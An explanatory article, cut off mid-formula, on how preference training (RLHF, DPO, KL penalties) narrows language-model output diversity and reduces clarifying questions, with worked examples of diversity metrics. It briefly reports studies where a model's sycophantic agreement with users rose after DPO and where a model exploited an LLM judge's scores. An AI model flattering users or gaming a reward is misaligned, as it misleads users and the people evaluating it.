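# How preference-based training affects the variety of language model outputs and conversational grounding

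## How language models are trained on preferences

Preference training is a stage in building a chat assistant. Developers take a language model that already predicts text well and adjust it using judgments of which of two answers is better. This stage accounts for much of the helpful manner of assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers have asked whether it also narrows the range of what a model writes and makes the model less likely to check that it has understood the user.

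Suppose someone types "write me a résumé" into a language model without mentioning the job, their work history or the country they live in. If they sent the same request ten times, the model might write ten quite different résumés, or ten versions of the same one, each for a marketing manager with a business degree. It might also start a reply by asking what job the person wants. Researchers study how alike the ten replies are as a matter of output diversity, and whether the model asks that question as a matter of conversational grounding, which is the work people do in conversation to make sure they understand each other.

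### From predicting text to answering

Training begins with a base model, a neural network that has learned only to predict text. It reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole answer follows by multiplication, as Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) set out in *RLHF Deciphered*. For a prompt x and an answer y made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ:

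p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and the diversity of its outputs depends largely on how those probabilities are spread across the responses.

Pretraining teaches a model to assign higher probability to real text, most of which is not a reply to anyone. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that is asked "What is the capital of France?" and may continue with more questions about capitals. Asked for a résumé, a base model might write one, or it might write the rest of a forum post in which someone wanted one. Ten replies from it would differ a good deal, partly because some would be useless.

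To write an answer, the software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it and repeats. A setting called temperature (T) changes the probabilities by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. Suppose the job title in the résumé starts with "Marketing" with probability 0.6, "Software" with 0.3 and "Nurse" with 0.1. At T = 1 these probabilities are unchanged. At T = 0.5 they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at T = 2 about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As T approaches zero, the software always picks the most probable token, and all ten résumés come out the same. A model's answers can therefore look varied or monotonous because of the temperature setting rather than its training.

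Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model to answer prompts. Developers collect prompts with example answers and continue training the model to predict the next token on those examples. They also wrap each message in a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe became standard. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million examples, most of them written by other language models.

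SFT trains a model to imitate example answers, so the model learns the writers' habits along with the content. If the writers never asked the user anything, SFT alone could teach the model not to ask questions.

### Collecting and scoring preferences

Preference training needs comparisons between answers. For InstructGPT, a team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time.

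Two features of this procedure matter for requests like the one for a résumé. First, the contractors had not sent the prompts themselves. Ouyang and colleagues asked them to infer what the user had meant and to skip any prompt whose task was very unclear, so the most ambiguous requests tended to drop out of the data. Second, raters usually judge only the last answer in a conversation, but a clarifying question helps only after the user has replied and the model has used the reply. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that existing models seldom ask such questions because raters who see only the next turn prefer a complete answer that presumes too much to a question that leaves the task unfinished. Raters could judge better if they saw longer conversations, but these cost more to judge, and Casper, Davies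 and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, count that trade-off among the method's lasting limits.

The next step turns comparisons into scores. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score r and assumes that raters choose answer A over answer B with probability

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

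where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Let A be a finished résumé with a score of 2 and B a question about the job with a score of 1. The formula predicts that raters choose the résumé 73 per cent of the time. With a gap of 3 instead of 1 the figure is 95 per cent. Only the gap counts, so adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing.

A reward model is a language model that outputs such a score instead of text. Developers fit it by minimising −log σ(r(A) − r(B)) over the compared pairs, where A is the answer the rater preferred. This pushes the scores of preferred answers above those of rejected ones. In a test with InstructGPT's data, reward models correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of the choices made by the labelers whose data they were trained on, and 69.6 per cent of those made by a held-out group. Because each answer gets only one score, the model cannot distinguish careless raters from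 raters who wanted a different kind of résumé.

### Training on the scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to score well. The model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The classic choice of algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each single update small. Over the whole run, a further term restrains the model. Training maximises the average of

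r(x, y) − β log( p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ),

where p is the model in training and p₀ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which preference training started. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far p has moved from p₀, and the whole term is the KL penalty. A larger weight β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

In practice β is small. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports runs with β = 0.05, and 0.0325 with the largest reward models. If the model writes an answer ten times as often as the reference model does, the penalty at β = 0.05 is 0.05 × log 10, or about 0.12 points of reward, which is small compared with the one-point gap in the résumé example.

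According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves diversity by stopping the model from settling on a few high-reward answers. But the reference is normally the SFT model, so the penalty does not restore any of the base model's variety that SFT has already removed.

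The same paper introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which does without a separate reward model. The RLHF objective has an exact solution, and from it one can work backwards to express the reward of an answer as β log(p/p₀) plus a quantity that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between rewards, so that quantity cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can compute directly from a stored pair, with A preferred to B:

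−log σ( β log( p(A | x) / p₀(A | x) ) − β log( p(B | x) / p₀(B | x) ) )

If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, the model implies that raters choose A only about 53 per cent of the time, so the loss keeps pushing the two probabilities apart. The loss depends only on the gap between them, so both can fall as long as the rejected answer's falls faster. This often happens, and Lambert reports a suggestion that the lost probability goes to answers that appear nowhere in the training pairs.

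Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model without further training the language model. The software draws N answers from the language model and shows the user the one with the highest reward score. Ten users who ask for a résumé might then all receive the type that the reward model scores highest, although the language model still generates other types. Developers can also fine-tune the language model on the highest-scoring answers, a method called rejection sampling, which typically starts from 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt.

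Human comparisons are slow and expensive, and many current training recipes use another language model as the judge instead. For example, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists the preference pairs in the DPO stage of Olmo 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. GPT-4.1 judged 125,000 of them. Another 125,000 had no judge and relied on a rule of thumb that prefers a large model's answer to one from a much smaller model in the same family. The remaining 10,000, about 4 per cent of the total, come from a part of the dataset made for multi-turn conversations. Human raters' tastes are therefore at most an indirect cause of any repetitiveness in a model trained this way.

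### Rewards from checkable answers

Many models now also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is easy to confuse with RLHF but is not preference training. A program checks whether a maths answer is right or whether code passes its tests, and the model receives a reward based on the result. Sampling, scoring and updating work much as they do in RLHF, often with a KL penalty, but the reward comes from a test of correctness and does not depend on anyone comparing answers.

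Reinforcement learning can remove nearly all of a model's variety on a prompt even without preference data. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded models only for producing one particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B produced it 3.5 per cent of the time before training and 99.9 per cent of the time afterwards. Qwen3-8B never produced it before training, so it never earned a reward and learned nothing. Because the task allowed only one right output by design, it is a poor guide to how much ordinary maths training affects a model's essays or résumés.

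The stages also overlap in some recipes. The training of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, ended with a round of reinforcement learning that combined checkable rewards with reward models for general preferences. Lambert writes that by 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models (more than ten for DeepSeek V4) and then using all of them to train a single final model.

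### Why a chat model and its base model make a poor comparison

One claim about preference training is that it reduces diversity, making a model's answers more alike even where many different answers would work. Another is that it weakens grounding, making the model less likely to ask clarifying questions or otherwise check its understanding. Few dispute that models seldom ask such questions, and *Let Me Clarify* (2026) still describes this behaviour as scarce in practice, but whether preference training causes the scarcity is a separate question.

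If a deployed chat model and its base model respond differently to the same prompts, preference training may not be the only cause. The chat model has also gone through SFT and training on checkable answers, and it is run with a chat template, any hidden instructions from the developer and possibly a different temperature. Even a stage called RLHF may include more than preference training. The main InstructGPT models, for example, kept learning from ordinary pretraining text during PPO.

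A base model may already have been trained on text in the style of an assistant. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning in the last phases of base training. For some chat models, including Qwen 3 32B, the developer has not released a base model.

A better test compares a model just before and just after one stage, which is possible with Olmo 3 because its developers released a checkpoint from every stage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* uses this comparison to study a different behaviour, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate of such agreement more than doubled from the SFT checkpoint to the DPO checkpoint and remained high after the later training on checkable answers. The researchers then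 repeated the DPO stage on parts of its data. Training on only the GPT-judged pairs produced less agreement than training on only the large-model, small-model pairs, so the rise depended on the choice of pairs as well as on DPO itself.

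## What output diversity is and how it is measured

Ten résumés that all describe the same marketing manager lack variety, even if no two share a sentence. Measures of diversity that compare meanings would detect this, but those that compare words would not. One measure can rise while another falls, so a claim that training reduces diversity means little unless the measure is specified.

### Within one prompt and across prompts

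Per-input diversity is how much a model's answers to one prompt differ from each other. Across-input diversity is how much its answers to different prompts differ from each other. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, give a formula for each. Let D be any function that takes a set of texts and returns a diversity score. Sample K answers to each of N prompts, and call the set of answers to the i-th prompt Oᵢ. Then:

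per-input diversity = ( D(O₁) + D(O₂) + … + D(O_N) ) / N

across-input diversity = D( the first answer from O₁, the first answer from O₂, …, the first answer from O_N )

With K = 16 and N = 500, the per-input figure is an average over 500 sets of 16 answers, and the across-input figure is a single score for one set of 500 answers.

A model can have high across-input diversity and low per-input diversity, or the reverse. Suppose diversity is the chance that two answers picked at random are different. Model A always gives the same answer to a given prompt, but a different answer to each new prompt, so its per-input diversity is 0 and its across-input diversity is 1. Model B ignores the prompt and gives one of two stock answers with equal probability, so it scores 0.5 on both. Someone who presses "regenerate" would notice that A repeats itself, while a teacher who reads thirty essays on thirty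 topics would notice that B does. Researchers call both problems mode collapse, meaning that outputs concentrate on a few answers or one style when many would be acceptable.

### Short answers

Diversity is easiest to measure when answers are short enough to count. Suppose a model that is asked to name a fruit gives three answers with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while people give four answers with shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The collision probability C is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. It equals the sum of the squared shares:

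- model: 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54
- people: 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30

The inverse, 1/C, is the effective number of answers, which is how many equally likely answers would collide as often. It is 1.85 for the model and 3.33 for people. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) defines the collision ratio as the model's collision probability divided by that of the target population, which here is 0.54/0.30 = 1.8. The model's answers are less varied than people's when the ratio is above 1 and more varied when it is below 1.

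The ratio uses the variety in people's answers as the standard for how much a model's answers should vary, which a diversity score alone does not provide. Nearly everyone gives the same answer when asked for the capital of France, so a model that always says "Paris" has a ratio close to 1. But the ratio does not depend on which answers the model gives. A model that spread its answers 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 over four fruits that no person had named would also have a ratio of exactly 1.

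The effective number also depends on how much weight rare answers get. Ecologists, who count species in the same way, use a family of effective numbers with an order q, defined as (Σ pᵠ)^(1/(1−q)), where p is the share of each answer. The orders 1 and infinity are limits of this formula. For the fruit example they give:

| Order q | What it amounts to | Model | People | People ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
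| 0 | number of different answers | 3 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 1 | exponential of the entropy | 2.23 | 3.60 | 1.61 |
| 2 | inverse of the collision probability | 1.85 | 3.33 | 1.80 |
| infinity | inverse of the largest share | 1.43 | 2.50 | 1.75 |

The model therefore has between 56 and 75 per cent of people's variety, depending on the order.

Counting exact matches is useless for essays because two long texts are almost never identical. Skobelev and colleagues instead use a similarity score between 0 and 1, so C becomes the expected similarity of two answers. This requires deciding what counts as similar, which is difficult.

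### Wording

The most common measure of variety in wording is distinct-n, the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) across all the answers divided by the total number of n-grams. The answers "I like ripe apples", "I like ripe pears" and "I like ripe apples" contain 12 words, 5 of them different, so distinct-1 is 0.42.

Plain distinct-n penalises long text. Each extra word adds one to the total but adds to the number of different words only if it has not appeared before. As Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, point out, psychologists had run into this problem decades earlier when they used the same ratio to assess children's speech. Their remedy, expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD), divides by the number of different tokens that random text of the same length would contain. If a text has C tokens (here a count, not a probability)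 and each comes at random from a vocabulary of V, a given token never appears with probability ((V − 1)/V)^C. This gives:

EAD = N / ( V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C) )

where N is the number of different tokens observed.

The correction is weak for short texts. With a vocabulary of 30,522 and 1,000 tokens of output, EAD divides by about 984 instead of 1,000, so it is almost the same as plain distinct-1. For longer n-grams, the result depends on the implementation. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) raises the vocabulary size to the power n, which gives the number of possible n-grams. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses the plain vocabulary size and caps the score at 1. For a set of answers with 20,000 word pairs, 16,000 of them distinct, the first method gives 0.80 and the second gives 1.09, which is capped at 1. EAD scores from different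 papers are therefore hard to compare.

EAD also pools the n-grams from all the answers, so it cannot distinguish repetition within an answer from repetition across answers, and it counts paraphrases as variety. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) illustrates the paraphrase problem with Self-BLEU, which measures n-gram overlap between answers. The paper compares two sets of four sentences about a couple, a dog and a park. In one set, the couple sometimes leave the dog at home, or the subject is the dog's enjoyment. The other set mostly rearranges one sentence about a daily walk, yet Self-BLEU rates it as more diverse.

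### Meaning

To compare meanings, researchers use an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two lists is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Mean embedding distance is one minus the average cosine over all pairs of answers:

D = 1 − ( 2 / (K(K − 1)) ) × Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

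where eᵢ is the embedding of answer i. A value near 0 means that all K answers have nearly the same embedding. Many studies use Sentence-BERT, a family of embedding models for sentences and short passages.

Variety in wording can rise while variety in meaning falls. When Karouzos and colleagues compared a base model's stories with those of a fully trained version, variety in wording (EAD) rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while variety in meaning (embedding distance) fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A model can change the hero's name, the sentence order and the adjectives each time and still tell the same story. Part of the rise in EAD could also come from less repetition within each story, because EAD does not distinguish this from more variety between stories.

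Embedding distance can also miss differences that matter to the reader. It reduces each text to a single point, so two essays on the same policy can have similar embeddings even if one argues for the policy and the other argues against it.

### Contradiction and entailment

A third kind of measure captures disagreement between answers on the same topic. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (Stasaski and Hearst, 2022) introduced NLI as a way to measure the diversity of responses. In the version that Karouzos and colleagues use, a classifier is applied to each pair of sentences in both orders. The pair's similarity is the probability of entailment minus the probability of contradiction, averaged over the two orders. Diversity is one minus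 the average similarity across pairs.

"She managed a marketing team for ten years" entails "She has worked in marketing", but the reverse does not hold. If the classifier gives a difference of 0.9 in one order and 0 in the other, the pair has a similarity of 0.45 and contributes 0.55 to the diversity score. A score near 0 means the answers all imply each other, 1 means they are logically unrelated, and above 1 means contradictions outweigh entailments.

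These classifiers were trained on single sentences, so long answers have to be split into sentences. Kirk and colleagues sample sentences from each answer, while Karouzos and colleagues compare the first sentence of one answer with the first sentence of another, the second with the second, and so on. The second method could easily miss the overlap between two essays that make the same points in a different order. High scores are also ambiguous. On contested political and moral questions, Karouzos and colleagues found scores above 1 for some models but could not determine whether the models were expressing several viewpoints or were just inconsistent.

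### The Vendi score

One weakness of an average over pairs is that it rises less with each added kind of answer. Suppose answers fall into m equally common groups, identical within a group and unrelated between groups. The average distance between two random answers is 1 − 1/m, which is 0.5 for two groups, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) proposes a measure of the same name, which would be 2, 4 and 8 in these cases.

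The calculation has three steps. First, put the similarities between all n answers in an n × n table, with ones on the diagonal. Then divide the table by n and find its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ, which are never negative and sum to 1 for a suitable similarity function, such as the cosine. Finally, treat them as if they were shares and take the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi score = exp( −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ )

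For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The score is 2 when s is 0, about 1.75 when s is 0.5, and 1 when s is 1. For n answers, the score ranges from 1, when all are identical, to n, when all are unrelated. If similarity is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, the score equals the effective number of order 1, which was 2.23 for the fruit model.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to other orders q. The score is more sensitive to rare items at small orders and most sensitive to duplicates at infinite order. Any fault in the similarity function still affects the score. Many studies compute it from the same embeddings as the mean embedding distance, and Karouzos and colleagues warn that agreement between the two is then expected and doesn't independently confirm the result.

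### Next-token entropy

All the measures so far need only the finished answers, but researchers can also compute entropy from the model's probabilities. At each position in the text, entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is a token's probability and the sum covers all tokens that could come next. It is 0 bits if one token is certain and 1 bit if only two tokens are possible and they are equally likely. Researchers then average the entropy over positions.

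Average entropy per token can stay high even when every story ends the same way. Suppose a 200-token story has 50 places where the model chooses evenly between two interchangeable words, such as "big" and "large". Those choices add up to 50 bits, or 0.25 bits per token, and allow about a million billion different texts, all with the same plot. If the model is also equally likely to let the hero live or die, that adds one bit and raises the average to 0.255. If training then fixed the ending but left the synonyms alone, the average would fall by only 2 per cent, and few researchers would notice. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, arguing that when studies report higher token entropy as a gain in diversity, the gain may not be in anything that matters for the task.

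### What else changes the numbers

Most diversity measures vary with answer length, and models trained with RLHF tend to write longer answers. Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in diversity between their instruction-following models. They suspected that the measures were at fault, because they are suited to outputs of about a sentence. Their main comparison uses summaries, which are short.

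**Temperature.** Kirk and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, and Karouzos and colleagues at 0.6. At 0.6, the fruit model's shares would change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to about 0.86, 0.11 and 0.03, and its collision ratio against people would rise from 1.8 to 2.5 without further training. Karouzos and colleagues also used top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens needed to reach a total probability of p, here 0.95. This would remove the third fruit. They applied the same settings to every model, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but the base model ran well below its recommended temperature of 1.

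**Number of samples.** Small samples make a population look less varied than it is. If a researcher asks n people to name a fruit and estimates the collision probability C by summing the squares of the observed shares, each person counts as matching themselves. This adds (1 − C)/n to the estimate on average. With ten people, 0.30 becomes 0.37, and the effective number falls from 3.33 to about 2.7. Counting only pairs of different people removes this bias. Sample size also limits the Vendi score, which cannot exceed 16 for 16 answers.

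Karouzos and colleagues, Jain and colleagues, and Zhang, Peng and Bollegala each used a different embedding model, so a distance of 0.2 in one paper may not mean the same as 0.2 in another. For code, Karouzos and colleagues added a second embedding model built for code, because a general-purpose model may mostly capture surface similarities between programs.

### Do the measures agree with people?

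Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, ran the best-known check. They asked crowd workers to write five responses to a prompt that were as different as possible in content. The same workers then picked one of their responses and rephrased it five times, keeping the meaning and changing the words. A good measure of content should score the first set above the second. Tevet and Berant did this for three tasks, with 200 sets for each, and calculated the rank correlation between each measure and the type of set:

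| Measure | Story endings | Replies to online comments | Completions of a three-word opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Sentence-BERT distance | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Ratings by other people | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Embedding distance did much better than measures of wording and somewhat worse than human ratings. On the replies, even the best cut-off on the human ratings sorted only 81 per cent of sets correctly.

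A second test reversed the order. Language models wrote the responses at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2, and each measure was judged by how well it tracked the temperature. Distinct n-grams had correlations with temperature of 0.76 to 0.91, compared with 0.69 to 0.81 for human raters. Tevet and Berant took this as a hint that temperature mostly changes the wording of a text. If they are right, raising the temperature is a poor way to get different stories from a model that always writes the same one.

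Kirk and colleagues cite this work in support of all three of their measures (EAD, embedding distance and NLI), but it supports them unevenly. The wording measure did poorly at measuring diversity of content. The work did not test the NLI measure, which appeared two years later. The responses were also mostly one sentence long, so the results are weak evidence about essays.

In more recent tests, meaning-based measures have also outperformed wording-based ones, with some exceptions. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala tested twelve measures on sets of everyday sentences. They used GPT-4o as the main rater after finding that it agreed with human raters on 80.6 per cent of a sample of 70 pairs. On their main dataset, measures based on embeddings picked the more diverse of two sets 72 to 81 per cent of the time, compared with 47 to 74 per cent for measures based on n-grams and 50 per cent for guessing.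 On a second dataset, in which models explained why a statement made no sense, the two kinds of measure did about equally well.

Shuffling all the words in each sentence raised the average distinct-4 score from 93.0 to 99.9 out of 100. Embedding distance also rose, from 26.8 to 42.0, when the sentences were grammatical nonsense. A base model can therefore score high on diversity just because it rambles.

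Tevet and Berant found in pilot studies that human raters have the opposite bias and give low diversity scores to varied but poor text. They therefore had workers judge quality first, then told them to ignore it when rating diversity. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Three people rated each set of five stories, and one training method scored relatively lower on diversity with these raters than on the automatic measure, possibly because its stories were weaker. In the same study, a diversity score learned by a model matched the raters' ranking of the three methods more closely than cosine distance would have.

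Jain and colleagues argue that the right measure depends on the task. Two solutions to a maths problem differ if they use different strategies, and two stories differ if they have different plots or settings. In their study, 11 people judged whether a user would find the two answers in each of 105 pairs meaningfully different. Correlations with the majority vote were about 0.8 for embedding distance and 0.65 for vocabulary. They were 0.90 or higher for language models that had instructions on what counts as a difference in each type of task. The test may overstate the accuracy of these language-model judges, because some of the pairs came from prompts that asked for variation in exactly the ways the judges looked for.

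Standard diversity measures can misjudge whether two mathematical solutions use different approaches. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, had people label 80 pairs of correct solutions as using the same approach or different ones. Both n-gram and embedding distance missed some real differences, because solutions to the same problem share a lot of text, such as the restated question, whatever the method. Both also gave false differences when solutions were trivially reworded. Local edits such as changing y = mx + b to mx − y + b = 0 were enough to push solutions with the same approach further apart than solutions with different approaches.

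A GPT-5.2 judge agreed with the human labels on 85 per cent of pairs, compared with 80 per cent agreement between the human annotators. But when Lee and colleagues used an LLM judge's diversity score as a training reward, the model learned to exploit the judge's preferences instead of broadening its approaches.

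## How the training objective concentrates outputs

RLHF trains a model to maximise reward minus a KL penalty. This objective has an exact mathematical solution, and a model that reached it would often give answers much less varied than the raters' preferences, even if the reward model were perfect. Several researchers therefore argue that mode collapse follows from the objective rather than from a fault in how developers optimise it.

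### The optimum

Leaving out the prompt, training maximises the average of r(y) − β log(p(y)/p₀(y)) over the model's answers y. The derivation here follows GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the objective is the same as

−β × the average of [ log p(y) − log( p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) ].

The quantities p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not sum to one, but dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into probabilities:

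p\*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between p and p\*. Training cannot change Z, so it can only raise the objective by reducing the KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best possible model is therefore p\*, which is also the optimum for DPO. It gives each answer a probability proportional to the answer's probability under the reference model times exp(reward/β).

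Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write résumé A or résumé B, and 60 per cent of raters prefer A. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The optimal model writes A 1.5^(1/β) times as often as B. At β = 1 this ratio is 1.5, so the model writes A 60 per cent of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer it. At β = 0.1 the ratio is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so the model writes A 98 per cent of the time. The effective number of answers falls from 2 under the reference model to 1.03.

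Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive the same rule for any split among raters and put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. The table gives the share of A in the optimal model's answers:

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | 99.97% | almost 100% |
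| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. This means β values are not comparable between papers that scale their rewards differently. The table also assumes that the reward model has learned the true split among raters. Datasets rarely contain many ratings of the same pair, so the reward model has to estimate the split from other comparisons.

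### Equally good answers

When one divides the optimal probabilities of two answers, Z cancels:

p\*(A)/p\*(B) = p₀(A)/p₀(B) × exp( (r(A) − r(B))/β )

If two answers have equal rewards, the last factor is 1 and they keep their reference ratio at any β. Suppose the reference model writes a marketing résumé with probability 0.6, a software résumé with probability 0.3 and a nursing résumé with probability 0.1. If the first two have a reward of 1 and the nursing résumé has a reward of 0, then at β = 0.05 the optimal model writes the marketing résumé two thirds of the time, the software résumé one third of the time and the nursing résumé practically never. The objective nearly eliminates the low-reward answer but keeps the two-to-one ratio between the other two.

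The same property means that training does not correct an imbalance between equally rewarded answers. If the reference model is a hundred times as likely to give one as the other, the optimal model is too, and lowering β does not change that. Exact ties are unlikely with a learned reward model. At β = 0.05, a reward gap of 0.1 points between two answers multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by 7.4, so even a slight tendency among raters to prefer familiar text (typicality bias) could determine which of two otherwise equal answers the model favors.

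When the higher-reward answer is less likely under the reference model, β determines which answer the trained model favours. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one answer had a reward of 0.75 and another a reward of 1, but the reference model was about 6.7 times as likely to give the first. The formula predicts that the two become equally likely under the trained model at β = 0.25/ln 6.7, or about 0.13. As predicted, the trained model favoured the lower-reward answer at β = 0.15 and the higher-reward one at β = 0.10.

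### Does the direction of the KL penalty matter?

KL divergence is not symmetric. The usual penalty, called reverse KL, averages log(p/p₀) over answers from the model in training. Forward KL averages log(p₀/p) over answers from the reference model. Textbooks often describe reverse KL as "mode seeking", because a distribution fitted with it tends to settle on one peak of the target, and forward KL as "mass covering". Some researchers have therefore used a forward KL penalty to preserve diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this misdiagnoses the problem:

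1. Maximising reward with a reverse KL penalty is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL divergence between the model and p\*.
2. Reverse KL settles on one peak only when the model is too simple to match the whole target, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. Language models are flexible enough to match a target with many peaks.
3. The variety that remains after successful training therefore depends on the shape of the target, which the rewards, the reference model and β determine together.
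4. Under common settings the target has one dominant peak. Either a small β magnifies small reward gaps, or equally rewarded answers start with very unequal probabilities. With β = 0.001 and a reward gap of 0.1, the better answer is more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.
5. A forward KL penalty gives a different target, β p₀(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. This target also concentrates on the best answers as β falls, and it also keeps equally rewarded answers in their reference ratio.

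The argument is convincing for equal rewards but weaker for unequal ones, where the direction can make a large practical difference. In the 60/40 example at β = 0.1, the forward target gives résumé A 89 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for the reverse target. At β = 0.01, résumé B keeps about 1 per cent under the forward target and less than one part in 10¹⁷ under the reverse target. As β shrinks, résumé B's share falls roughly in proportion to β under the forward target, but exponentially in 1/β under the reverse target.

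The published version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), claims that both directions of KL divergence "tend to" specify concentrated targets. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) attributes more of the problem to the penalty itself. It treats the mode-seeking reverse KL as a contributor when models are trained on checkable answers, and other divergences as a neglected remedy.

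### Preference collapse

A model would match the raters' preferences exactly if it gave each answer y with probability exp(r(y)) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all answers. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call this preference matching and show that standard RLHF does not achieve it. If 51 per cent of raters prefer one answer and 49 per cent prefer another, a model that maximises reward without any penalty always gives the first. With the penalty, the optimal model also depends on the reference model's probabilities, so even at β = 1 it matches the raters on a pair of answers only if the reference model is equally likely to give either.

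Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer A, but the reference model gives B 99 times as often. At β = 1 the odds of A are 1.5/99, so between the two, the optimal model gives A only 1.5 per cent of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case "preference collapse", in which some preferences virtually disappear from the model's output. They show that the bias remains if developers replace KL with any other f-divergence, a family of measures that includes both directions of KL.

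To see how common extreme ratios are, the researchers sampled two answers to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model's relative probability for one of the two was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because longer answers have much lower probabilities. The result is weak evidence of lost viewpoints, because a model may express an opinion often but in millions of different wordings, each of which is extremely improbable.

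Preference matching is not always desirable. If 40 per cent of raters overlooked an error, a matching model would repeat the error 40 per cent of the time. Xiao and colleagues require matching only for prompts without a single correct answer. Slocum and colleagues add that raters disagreed on 37 per cent of comparisons in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, and that much of this disagreement is probably noise. If so, giving the majority some extra weight may filter out mistakes, as a vote would.

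### How much variety the penalty protects

The KL penalty does contain some protection against collapse. Written out, the negative of the KL divergence is

H(p) + Σ p(y) log p₀(y),

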